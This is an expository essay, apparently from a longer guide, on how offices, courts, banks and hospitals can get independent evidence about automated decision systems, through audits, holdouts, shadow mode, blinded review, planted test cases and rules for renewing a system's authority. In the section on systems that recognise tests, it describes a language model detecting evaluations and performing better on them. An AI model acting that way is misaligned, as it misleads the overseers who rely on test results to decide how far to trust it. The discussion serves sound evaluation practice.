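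An audit of any practical size cannot reliably detect rare but severe failures. If an office closes 100,000 claims a year and one closure wrongly causes a family to lose its home, an audit of 3,000 closures has a 3% chance of including that case. An audit that finds no such cases is still compatible with up to 100 of them a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would require auditing 300,000 closures, or three years' worth, without finding a case, and the software would probably have changed by then.

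The office can improve its chances of catching serious mistakes by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm, perhaps among tenants with no other income, and reweighting the results, although this helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of.

### Holdouts and trials

To find out what would have happened without the system, an office needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen set of cases that staff decide without the system or without regard to its output.

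If staff never see the system's output in the holdout cases, the output cannot change the outcomes of those cases. The holdout also provides a baseline of human decisions on the same kind of cases from the same period. That baseline may still reflect what staff have learned or forgotten while using the system in their other cases.

If staff instead go against the output, the holdout can supply missing outcomes. In an earlier example, a bank knew only that its software's error rate was between 3.5% and 33.5%, because it had no outcomes for the 30% of applicants it had refused. Suppose it now lends to 300 of those applicants, chosen at random. The software predicted that all 300 would default, but 60 repay. The estimated overall error rate would then be 9.5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points of sampling error. If each loan was for £2,000, the bank would lose up to £480,000 on the 240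 applicants who defaulted.

A court can hardly release defendants at random if it considers them dangerous. Liu and colleagues observe that in fields where the consequences rule out randomising final decisions, people often oversee those decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomised the advice in their Dane County trial, showing the judge the risk score in 948 hearings and withholding it in 943. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendations 5.6 points more often when shown the score, but even with nearly 1,900 hearings, the range of error was about 1.7 to 9.5 points.

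*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a newer trial of the same score in four Utah counties. The judges held no hearing. They read the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal history they looked up, and for randomly chosen defendants they also saw the score and its recommendation.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
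| Recommendation was release, and the judge agreed | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Recommendation was release, but the judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Recommendation was against release, but the judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Recommendation was against release, and the judge agreed | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points, much as in Dane County. But the Utah judges were generally harsher than the recommendations, while the Dane County judge was usually more lenient. An evaluator who knew only one of these courts could easily be wrong about whether the score would make another court harsher.

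The lottery doesn't show whether the additional releases in Utah were right, since nobody observes how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved without it. Imai and colleagues therefore assume that their data include everything that influenced the judges. This is more plausible in Utah than for a loan officer who meets applicants, because the researchers obtained the files and the judges never met the defendants. They used a language model to adjust for the text of the officers' statements. The assumption could still fail if, for example, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case. The trial also left out people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read, so it provides less evidence about them.

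### How a trial can change the way staff decide

Analysts of such trials usually assume that what a judge does in one case does not depend on whether she saw the score in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is often doubtful. They model three choices by the experimenter that could change how readily a judge follows the score:

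- The share of her cases that include the score. A judge who sees it only occasionally may ignore it to keep her decisions consistent.
- The threshold for calling somebody high-risk. If it is low, the judge may receive more warnings than she can act on and start to disregard them.
- The accuracy of the model. If the judge learns of its mistakes, she may trust it less.

Suppose always following the score's recommendations would change judges' decisions from release to detention in 30% of cases. In one trial, every judge sees the score in a random half of her cases. In another, some judges see it in all their cases and the others see it in none. The figures below are invented but follow Raji and Liu's formulas.

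| Assumed behaviour | How often judges follow the score if they see it in half their cases | How often if they see it in all | Measured rise in detention, lottery by case | Measured rise in detention, lottery by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity increases reliance | 50% | 80% | 15 points | 24 points |
| Frequent warnings reduce reliance | 30% | 20% | 9 points | 6 points |

For the first row, the gap between the two trials is `a × ρ / 2`, where ρ is the share of decisions that the recommendations would change if followed (0.3), and a is the increase in how often a judge follows them as her exposure rises from none of her cases to all of them (0.6). For the second row, Raji and Liu multiply the gap by the share of people the model classifies as high-risk, and the gap changes sign. A lottery by case can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a court adopting the score for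 everyone.

Randomly choosing which judges see the score comes closer to full adoption, but it requires many judges because a difference between two could reflect their temperaments rather than the score. With enough judges, an evaluator could also vary the share of cases in which each one sees the score, such as a quarter, half or all, to test whether the amount of exposure matters.

Raji and Liu assumed that judges behave in these ways and simulated the behaviour with data from Dane County; they did not observe it. In the simulation on exposure, changing how they assigned the score altered its estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The Dane County researchers had tested whether seeing the score in one case affected decisions in others, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect a response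 to the share of cases with a score, because it only reshuffled the order of cases and kept that share the same. Utah's lottery kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, but judges still saw files both with and without a score.

### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, called a silent trial in medicine, a system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden. The output cannot change a patient's treatment or a doctor's opinion, so later outcomes and diagnoses are independent of it. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, shadow mode also tests the system on the real mix of cases and with the local equipment and workflow, which old training data may not reflect.

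*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. Before the model had influenced anyone's care, researchers ran it silently on new patients, and its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. They found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

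Many silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most reported the AUC and similar measures. Far fewer checked the outputs against a diagnosis established in the clinic, and those that did varied widely in how completely they checked. According to Adelaide University's release about the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there are still no formal guidelines for conducting silent trials.

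Even a careful silent trial cannot show how staff would respond to the output, because they never see it. Doctors might ignore a good model's alerts or accept a poor model's mistakes. A silent lending model still gets no repayment data for applicants whom loan officers refuse, and a silent sepsis model that uses doctors' orders as input still benefits from their suspicions, as the Epic model did in Michigan. If an AI agent would normally act in several steps, shadow mode properly tests only the first, because that step never takes effect and the agent never has to deal with its consequences.

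According to the orthopaedic guide, hospitals can usually get ethical approval faster for a silent trial than for one that affects care, though the ethics board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device. The main drawback is the time the trial takes, during which patients go without any benefit the system would have brought.

### Blinded adjudication

Reviewers who see the system's output may copy it. The annotators whose labels raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.79 did this. *Blinded adjudication* prevents such copying by having people judge cases without seeing the output.

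Reviewers may be able to tell what the software decided even if the score is hidden on their screen. A letter in the file can reveal it, and so can the case's arrival if only flagged cases are sent for review. DWP's control group helps by adding random cases, but it helps less if those cases are scarce. If nine in ten referrals came from the model, an employee who assumed that every referral was rated high-risk would usually be right.

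The employees' decisions have revealed faults in DWP's model. In its fairness assessment, DWP found that the model referred people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, although employees were less likely to refuse those referrals. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, with no difference in how often employees then refused them. DWP decided to retrain the model. If employees had seen the ratings and followed them, their decisions would have hidden the mismatch between referrals and refusals.

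Forensic laboratories use blinding to check people rather than software. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports on 40 examinations in which the laboratory hid the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second. In eight of them (20%, with an uncertainty range of about 9% to 36%), the two examiners initially reached different conclusions, then agreed after discussion. Managers chose the cases, and without a comparable rate for ordinary examinations, it is unclear how many of the eight disagreements would have surfaced if the second examiner had seen the first's work.

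Blinded reviewers also make mistakes, which can make good software look bad. Suppose the software is right about 95% of 1,000 claims, a blinded reviewer is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 140 claims, so the software will appear to be only 86% accurate. If a senior colleague who is never wrong rechecks those 140, she will find that the software was right about 95 of them and the reviewer about 45. This raises the software's score to 95.5%, which is slightly too high because she never saw the five claims that both got wrong. There would be more such claims if the software and the reviewer tended to make the same mistakes. Rechecking a random sample of the claims they agreed on would help to find them.

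Blinding reviewers to the system's output doubles the work on each case, and it cannot undo the effects the system has already had on the evidence. For example, a file may contain little because a discouraging letter from the system led the applicant to submit less.

### Seeded cases

When the correct answers to real cases are unknown, an evaluator can plant cases whose answers are known. The Houston laboratory tests its analysts this way. Its quality staff invent a suspect and an offence, prepare evidence such as blood with a known alcohol level, and submit it through the police property room.

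Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratory completed 901 such cases and rated every one satisfactory. The total includes the 40 blinded firearms examinations, in which examiners knew they were taking part. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861, or 6%, as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer on some submission forms, and fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold one. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helps it count the recognised tests and make better ones.

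A "satisfactory" result can still include mistakes. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box that asked for fingerprint processing. The laboratory added another check as a result, but its score stayed perfect. The expected answer can also be wrong, as when staff preparing a cocaine sample contaminated it with methamphetamine and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

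*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases in which examiners compared pairs of items such as bullets. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called 31% of the same-gun pairs and 74% of the different-gun pairs inconclusive, so they ruled out a match for only about a quarter of the pairs from different guns. The laboratory did not count inconclusive answers as errors, partly because it had deliberately included some poor-quality items. A benefits system that passes difficult claims to staff could also appear to make no errors, so an evaluator should separately count the claims it leaves undecided.

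A benefits office could also plant errors to estimate the visible fraction. If it planted 200 wrong recommendations and caseworkers logged corrections to 30, it would estimate that staff record about 15% of the software's errors. This estimate leaves out errors that come to light through appeals, because the planted cases have no real claimants to file them.

Houston aims to plant cases equal to 5% of its monthly output. Supplies for the blood and urine tests cost $28,901 in 2018, but supplies for the other departments cost little. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

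### Systems that recognise tests

A regression that scores claims gives the same score whether a claim is real or planted, but a language model might recognise a test and behave differently. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Suppose a system gets 10% of real cases wrong but makes no mistakes on tests it recognises. If it recognises 20.6% of them, its measured error rate is 7.9%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1%. An evaluator who counts only the suspicions the system writes down may also underestimate how often it suspects a test.

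Random audits largely avoid this problem because the office chooses real cases after the system has decided them, so the system has nothing artificial to notice. Shadow mode also uses real cases, although an agent might notice that its actions have no effect. But rare, dangerous situations seldom appear in either, so evaluators often have to construct them, which makes recognition most troublesome in those situations.

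### Is it right to withhold or override a system?

A doctor with good evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives has a strong objection to hiding it for randomly chosen patients, because doing so would let some of them die for the sake of a measurement. But if her belief comes from the alert's operating record, she may not know whether the alert saves patients or distracts staff from sicker ones. In that case, nobody knowingly gives either group worse care, and refusing to test could leave every later patient with a harmful alert.

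A trial is justified only if there is real doubt about whether the alert helps and the trial is large enough to settle the question. If the alert cut deaths from 10 to 5 per 1,000 patients, a trial with about 4,700 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut deaths from 10 to 9, each group would need about 148,000 patients for the same chance. A hospital that withheld the alert from 2,000 patients to look for the smaller effect would put them at risk and learn almost nothing.

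Another objection to overriding a system is that it can put other people at risk. A lender that makes a few random loans mostly risks its own money, although a borrower who defaults suffers too. A court that released defendants by lottery would endanger strangers who had not agreed to take part and had nothing to gain. But some detained defendants would have appeared for trial and stayed out of trouble, and a court that never releases anyone like them cannot learn how many there are. Their loss of liberty is a serious harm, but the record does not show it as an error. A committee that considers only recorded harms will therefore tend to overestimate the harm of testing relative to the harm of leaving the system as it is.

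Consent is also difficult. In both trials of pretrial scores, defendants did not know whether the judge had seen their score. That protects the measurement, but it also means they could not object.

Some designs reduce these harms. If an office cannot install software in every branch at once, it can choose the order by lottery, so that the test makes no branch wait longer than necessary. A court can restrict a lottery to cases where either decision would be defensible. The results will then provide little evidence about clearer cases, where an error might be more serious.

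### Matching the design to the distortion

An office can combine designs, as DWP does when it mixes random cases with referrals and hides the risk rating from the employee who decides.

| Design | Distortion it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Verification bias, and the gaps left by missing appeals and unlogged corrections | Reviewers' mistakes, and outcomes that the system changed or prevented |
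| Holdout or trial that hides the output | Performativity, and comparison with an outdated human baseline | Outcomes missing because of staff decisions, and habits that staff formed while using the system |
| Holdout that overrides the output | Selective labels | Differences between the people in the lottery and those excluded from it as too risky |
| Shadow mode | Performativity, and the output's influence on staff | Label leakage, outcomes missing because of staff decisions, and no evidence of how staff would respond |
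| Blinded adjudication | Incorporation bias, and judgements copied from the output | Reviewers' own mistakes, and files that the system has already affected |
| Seeded cases | Masking, and uncertainty about the right answer | Tests that staff or the system recognise, and planted cases that are unlike real ones |

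## Who evaluates, and the rules for renewing authority

A random audit can mislead managers if the person who runs it wants a particular result, and an honest audit changes nothing if managers are free to ignore it. A decision to renew a system's authority can therefore go wrong in the data, the evaluator or the decision-maker:

- The data are independent if the system did not influence their collection or content.
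- The evaluator is independent if she gains nothing from a particular finding.
- The decision-maker is independent if he can refuse renewal without damage to his own job, budget or reputation.

Suppose the benefits office hires an outside auditor with no ties to the vendor to check its clean year. She reads the complaints log, the override log and all 1,000 closure records, and confirms that they show no errors. Her independence makes it unlikely that anybody doctored the count. But she sees only the errors that claimants appealed or caseworkers logged. If one error in ten reaches the logs, the clean year favours a good system by 2.5 to 1, whoever reads the logs.

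The office could instead have its own staff recheck 200 random closures without seeing the software's output. The results would be almost independent of the software, but a team leader who had argued for buying it might give it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Insiders do not always protect their employer. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its own fraud findings and reversed 70% of them, although only after claimants had sued.

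Even if the data and the evaluator are both independent, the manager who bought the software may be the one who decides whether to keep it. That manager can postpone the decision, or call the audit unrepresentative and order another.

### How much an evaluator can choose

An evaluator's choice of set-up can change a result even when the cases and correct answers stay the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, then compared its answers with those assigned by human coders. She tried eight reasonable set-ups, with differences in the prompt and output format, among other things. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the assigned topic varied across set-ups for 24.3% of the questions.

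When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the standard set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. By these figures, the filter removed about 290 questions, and the standard set-up had answered only about 40% of them correctly. An evaluator could defend the filter as removing ambiguous questions. But for 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a topic that differed from the human coding, so agreement between versions of one model does not replace a check against correct answers.

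A fixed threshold can hide a similar choice. Yorke applied the same rule to every set-up, that an output should be referred to a person if its confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. An office that agrees on a threshold therefore also has to agree on how to calculate the score.

### Rules for the renewal decision

Managers can remove much of this freedom by fixing the measure, the sample size and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose the benefits office wants to reject software that wrongly closes 1% of claims and keep software that wrongly closes 0.1%. The table compares three rules for a random audit, assuming that reviewers recognise every error and need 20 minutes per claim.

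| Rule | Chance that the 0.1% system passes | Chance that the 1% system passes | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 closures, no errors allowed | 74% | 5% | 100 hours |
| 475 closures, one error allowed | 92% | 5% | 158 hours |
| 475 closures, one error allowed, up to three attempts | Over 99.9% | 14% | Up to 475 hours |

The larger audit protects claimants just as well and is less likely to fail good software. Allowing three attempts nearly triples the bad system's chance of passing, so the rule should also state how many audits the office may run.

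The operator should not set the pass mark alone. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how US agencies learned to choose performance goals they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 but took 218, and later set its 2025 goal at 215. An agency can also choose measures that leave out errors. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its Automated Targeting System, which looks for dangerous travellers and cargo, was above target on every measure. These included uptime and the value of narcotics seized, but not accuracy or false positives.

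Authority should also expire unless somebody renews it. If the software keeps its authority until somebody proves harm, an office that sees few errors will keep using it almost regardless of how it performs. An expiry date puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But the office could also lose good software merely because nobody had time to audit it, and would then stop learning about it. A sensible compromise is to narrow the software's authority when it expires, for example to recommendations that a caseworker must check, or to shadow mode.

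The renewal report should give the error rate both before and after staff corrections. Managers need the corrected rate to decide whether to run the system for another year with the same reviewers, and the uncorrected rate to decide whether to remove those reviewers.

### Changes that require fresh evidence

An error rate describes the version of a system that the office tested. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran 32 constructed financial cases through four releases of the AI model Claude Opus over 185 days, with the same instructions each time. The most common verdict on each case was the same in the first two releases. In the third, it became more cautious on three cases, for example changing from "buy" to "hold". The cases that differed in the fourth release were a different set, so a stable overall score did not show which decisions had changed.

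Han also kept a model fixed and changed only how many copies of it worked on a case. One arrangement used a single agent, and another used ten, which passed reports to each other before the last one decided. At the most repeatable setting, each arrangement gave the same verdict whenever a case was rerun, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A vendor who says the model has not changed may therefore have changed the system. The experiment used a small model and invented cases. The result supports a new evaluation after such a change, but it does not favour either design, because Han did not test which arrangement was more often right.

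Four releases in 185 days means a new one about every two months. Repeating the 475-claim audit for each would take the office roughly 950 hours a year. It could save time by first running a fixed set of old claims through the new version and looking at every verdict that changed. But this would not test how the new version handles new kinds of claim, so the office would still need random audits. It would also need fresh evidence to extend the software to another branch or benefit, even if the software is identical.

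All these rules assume that the office can do without the software. If it receives 10,000 claims a month and its remaining staff can decide only 2,000 by hand, refusing renewal would leave 8,000 claims waiting after one month, so managers would have to renew almost anything. Han proposes that running a highly autonomous system without substantive human review also weakens people's ability to check it. He does not measure this, and the colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence about lost skill. An office can guard against both problems by having staff decide a random share of claims unaided, which also provides a holdout.

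### Dixon's rule for adjusting authority

Instead of renewing authority once a year, an organisation could adjust it continuously. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formula for this, with investment decisions as the main example. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a separately validated process:

`decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation`

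When α is 0 the AI has no authority, and when it is 1 the AI decides. Dixon's policy sets α at each step by weighing the expected gain against several penalties, including one for uncertainty about current conditions. The organisation estimates those conditions using Bayes' rule, with the AI's output as the new evidence. It starts with the probabilities it expects from past experience, multiplies each by the probability the AI assigns, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

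The penalty for uncertainty depends on a quantity that Dixon calls *Belief-at-Risk*:

`Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C`

H measures how undecided the organisation is between possible conditions, D measures how much its beliefs have just changed, and C measures how large a loss it expects. The policy multiplies Belief-at-Risk by α, so it penalises uncertainty only to the extent that the AI has authority.

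The weakness is that the AI supplies much of the evidence about how risky it is to trust it. Suppose the market is either calm, with no loss, or dangerous, with a loss of 1, and the organisation initially gives each a 50% probability. If the AI reports a 60% probability of calm, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.40. If it reports 99%, Belief-at-Risk falls to about 0.001. An AI that wrongly reports 99% therefore makes its own authority look about 300 times less risky than if it had reported 60%.

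Dixon separates evidence from confidence and proves that changing only the AI's reported confidence leaves its authority unchanged. But the proof varies only a confidence figure reported alongside the AI's probabilities and holds the probabilities fixed, so it does not protect against overconfidence in the probabilities themselves.

The policy also uses a measure of the AI's past reliability, which could correct for this. In financial markets that measure may be fairly independent, because prices become known whatever a small investor did. In a benefits office it would suffer from selective labels. Dixon acknowledges that giving the AI more authority today affects later observations and validation results, and the policy accounts for future consequences in setting α. But the rule for updating beliefs has no term for how α affected which outcomes the organisation saw.

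In simulations, Dixon's policy scored best of six when the AI was unstable, improving or good. A simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference process did slightly better when the AI was persistently poor. The score rewarded validated gains from the AI and penalised giving it authority when risk was high, which is close to what the policy is designed to do. In a replay of historical market data, the policy raised the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, from 0.83 to 0.99 when the AI was unreliable, but lowered it from 1.56 to 0.39 when the AI was reliable. No organisation used the policy to make live decisions in these tests.

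An office cannot close 60% of a claim, so it would have to interpret α differently. It could send a random 60% of claims to the software and the rest to caseworkers. The claims sent to caseworkers would be a holdout and supply some of the independent evidence that the formula lacks.

### Han's evidence-contingent delegation

Han would limit a system's authority according to how well the organisation can later explain and reconstruct its decisions. He calls the shortfall the *Verifiability Gap*:

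`gap = verification required − verification available, or 0 if that is negative`

A system with more authority requires more verification. One that only summarises a loan application needs less verification than one that refuses the loan. If the verification is insufficient for the system's authority, the organisation can narrow that authority, keep better records of each step, or preserve the model and data so that an auditor can rerun the decision. A material change to the model, the arrangement of agents or the records would require a new authorisation.

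Han says that the gap does not depend on whether a system's decisions are right. A system that wrongly closes 5% of claims has no gap if it keeps complete records, and a system that is never wrong may still have a large one. His rule can therefore justify restricting a system that nobody can check, but it does not justify extending a system's authority just because its decisions can be checked.

The records come largely from the system and its provider. Han accounts for this by scoring an explanation as the share of important steps the organisation recorded, multiplied by how faithfully the records reflect what happened. If the organisation recorded 90% of the steps with a faithfulness of 0.5, the explanation scores 0.45, and recording every step would raise the score only to 0.5. To estimate faithfulness, somebody has to test the records against the system's behaviour rather than rely on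 the system's explanations.

| Input | Where it comes from | Is it independent of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon: probabilities of current conditions | Past beliefs and the AI | No |
| Dixon: past reliability | Validation history | Only if outcomes become known whatever the AI decided |
| Dixon: reference recommendation | A separately validated process | Yes, if its staff and data stay separate from the AI |
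| Han: records and explanations | The system, its operator and its provider | No, but an outsider can use them to re-examine cases |

The proposals serve different purposes and could be combined. An office could use Han's rule to determine when it should reopen its decision, then use a random audit to get the reliability figure for a rule like Dixon's.

### What current rules require

Few rules for AI in government and banking require independent data. US federal agencies follow two memos that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. As Ho and colleagues describe the memos, M-25-21, on use, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before deployment, assess its benefits and risks, and monitor it afterwards. An independent reviewer within the agency must look for gaps in the assessment. M-25-22, on purchasing, requires contracts to allow regular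 monitoring and independent evaluation. These terms matter because vendors sometimes try to prevent testing. One AI company's draft licence for a prominent law school prohibited any "test or review" of its product, but the two sides removed the restriction in last-minute negotiations.

A later administration can rescind both memos. Ho and colleagues therefore look for firmer grounds for continuing evaluation in older law, and find them in three places:

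- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and compare the two.
- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan evaluations of significant programmes. OMB guidance under the Act endorses randomised trials as the best way to measure impact.
- Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and tests, and make contractors keep evidence that their products meet the contract's standards.

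Ho and colleagues see an advantage in making the vendor supply evidence, since agencies have few evaluators. But a vendor that collects the data can also influence it. They suggest agencies could require vendors to hire third parties to design and run the checks. This would make the evaluators more independent but leave open who chooses and pays them.

A trial in Colorado shows why an agency might want more than the vendor's evidence. Stanford researchers and the state's labour department ran a randomised trial of a generative AI tool that helped staff establish facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than historical figures, but the trial did not find the time savings it was designed to test. An office that relied on staff opinions and a before-and-after comparison would probably have bought the tool expecting it to save time.

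Agencies have seldom used these legal powers on AI. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. A central government unit that had completed over 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015 no longer exists.

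The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance for US banks from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. This covers the evaluator and, to some extent, the decision-maker, because a reviewer with influence is harder to ignore.

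According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators that issued the guidance, it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it might not cover a bank's version of Michigan's MiDAS, which compared two sets of records by fixed rules. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

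The consultancy Charles River Associates expects the guidance to shift internal auditors from retesting models to judging whether the bank manages them well (*MRM Guidance SR 26-2 In the Era of AI*, 2026). This could help if auditors find that the bank's testers lack independence. But if the testers rely on the operating record and the auditors no longer retest anything, nobody may notice how little evidence the record provides.

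Yorke compared 19 UK and 18 EU documents on AI in public services. The UK documents emphasise that public bodies should check their own use of AI. The EU documents place substantial testing duties on the companies that provide the AI, but leave them important choices about what to measure and what result is acceptable. In either case, the organisation that runs the test often has an interest in the result. Neither group consistently calls for organisations to report selective evaluation, such as the filter that raised accuracy to 79.0%.

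Frameworks from standards bodies are no more specific about authority. Dixon observes that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), like similar frameworks, describes what to monitor and document but generally gives no method for calculating how much authority an AI should have. Ho and colleagues describe a pilot in which NIST evaluated applications itself. Testers who used one application rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10, while experts who reviewed its output rated that risk at 3.58. For another application, the experts saw more risk than the testers did. Independent evaluators can therefore disagree, which is a reason to use more than one method.

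### When an AI company measures its own model

AI companies often build a system, use it in their own work, and collect the data on how well it performs. Anthropic, for example, had Claude classify how people supervise Claude. Such classifications can show a trend that does not exist.

Suppose a company tracks how much of its research its model leads by having the model rate 1,000 tasks. The model actually leads 200 of them. It correctly counts 180 of those and wrongly counts 120 of the other 800, so the company reports 30%. A year later the model still leads 200 tasks, but a new version does the rating. It again correctly counts 180 but wrongly counts 200 of the others, so the company reports 38%, even though only the rater has changed. Keeping the old version as the rater would prevent this false rise. Measuring the true share would require people who had not seen the ratings to judge a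 random sample of tasks.

The company could also embed outside evaluators, giving them desks, staff accounts and access to unreleased models. They would understand the work better than an auditor who received a summary, but they might grow close to the people they assess. The data would not be independent if the company still chose which tasks the evaluators saw, and their findings would not affect decisions if the company could keep them private and continue as before. Their agreement with the company would need to let them draw their own samples and report to somebody who can stop the work.

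### Objections to outside evaluation

Outside reviewers can make mistakes that staff would avoid, such as counting a closure as wrong because they do not know that the claimant withdrew the claim by telephone. Staff should be able to correct such mistakes, but if they challenge only the findings against the software, its error rate will look too low. The office can avoid this by also having staff explain a random sample of the closures that the reviewer accepted.

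Fees are a harder problem because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to avoid offending the company that pays her. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India as evidence that independent audits are more truthful, but an outside auditor is not independent if the audited firm can replace her. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all vendors pay into. Ho and colleagues suggest that foundations support a permanent non-profit evaluator of AI, modelled on MDRC, which has tested US social programmes since the 1970s.

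Outsiders may also test a system in conditions that never occur in use, particularly if they have no access to real cases. Ho and colleagues make the same criticism of standard benchmarks, which leave out how people use a system and how its inputs change. When a test has this flaw, the vendor can fairly reply that a poor result is weak evidence about its product. But a vendor that refuses access to real cases should not be able to use this defence, because it created the problem.

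Evaluation also takes time and money, and might delay useful software. Ho and colleagues accept that procedure for its own sake is a risk, but argue that clear tests can speed adoption because buyers learn what works and vendors have to compete on results.

The case for separating the roles holds even if insiders are honest. An evaluator has to decide which cases are ambiguous, what counts as an error and when to stop looking. If she would lose from a bad result, small and defensible choices can all lean the same way, as dropping the disputed questions did in Yorke's experiment. But complete separation would waste what insiders know, so it makes more sense to divide the work. In the benefits office, caseworkers could supply the files and explain unusual claims. An outside body could draw the sample, pay the reviewers and publish the result, and a senior official with no stake in the purchase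 could decide whether to renew. If this arrangement costs more than the software saves, the office can keep a caseworker's check on every closure and leave the vendor's request for wider authority unanswered.
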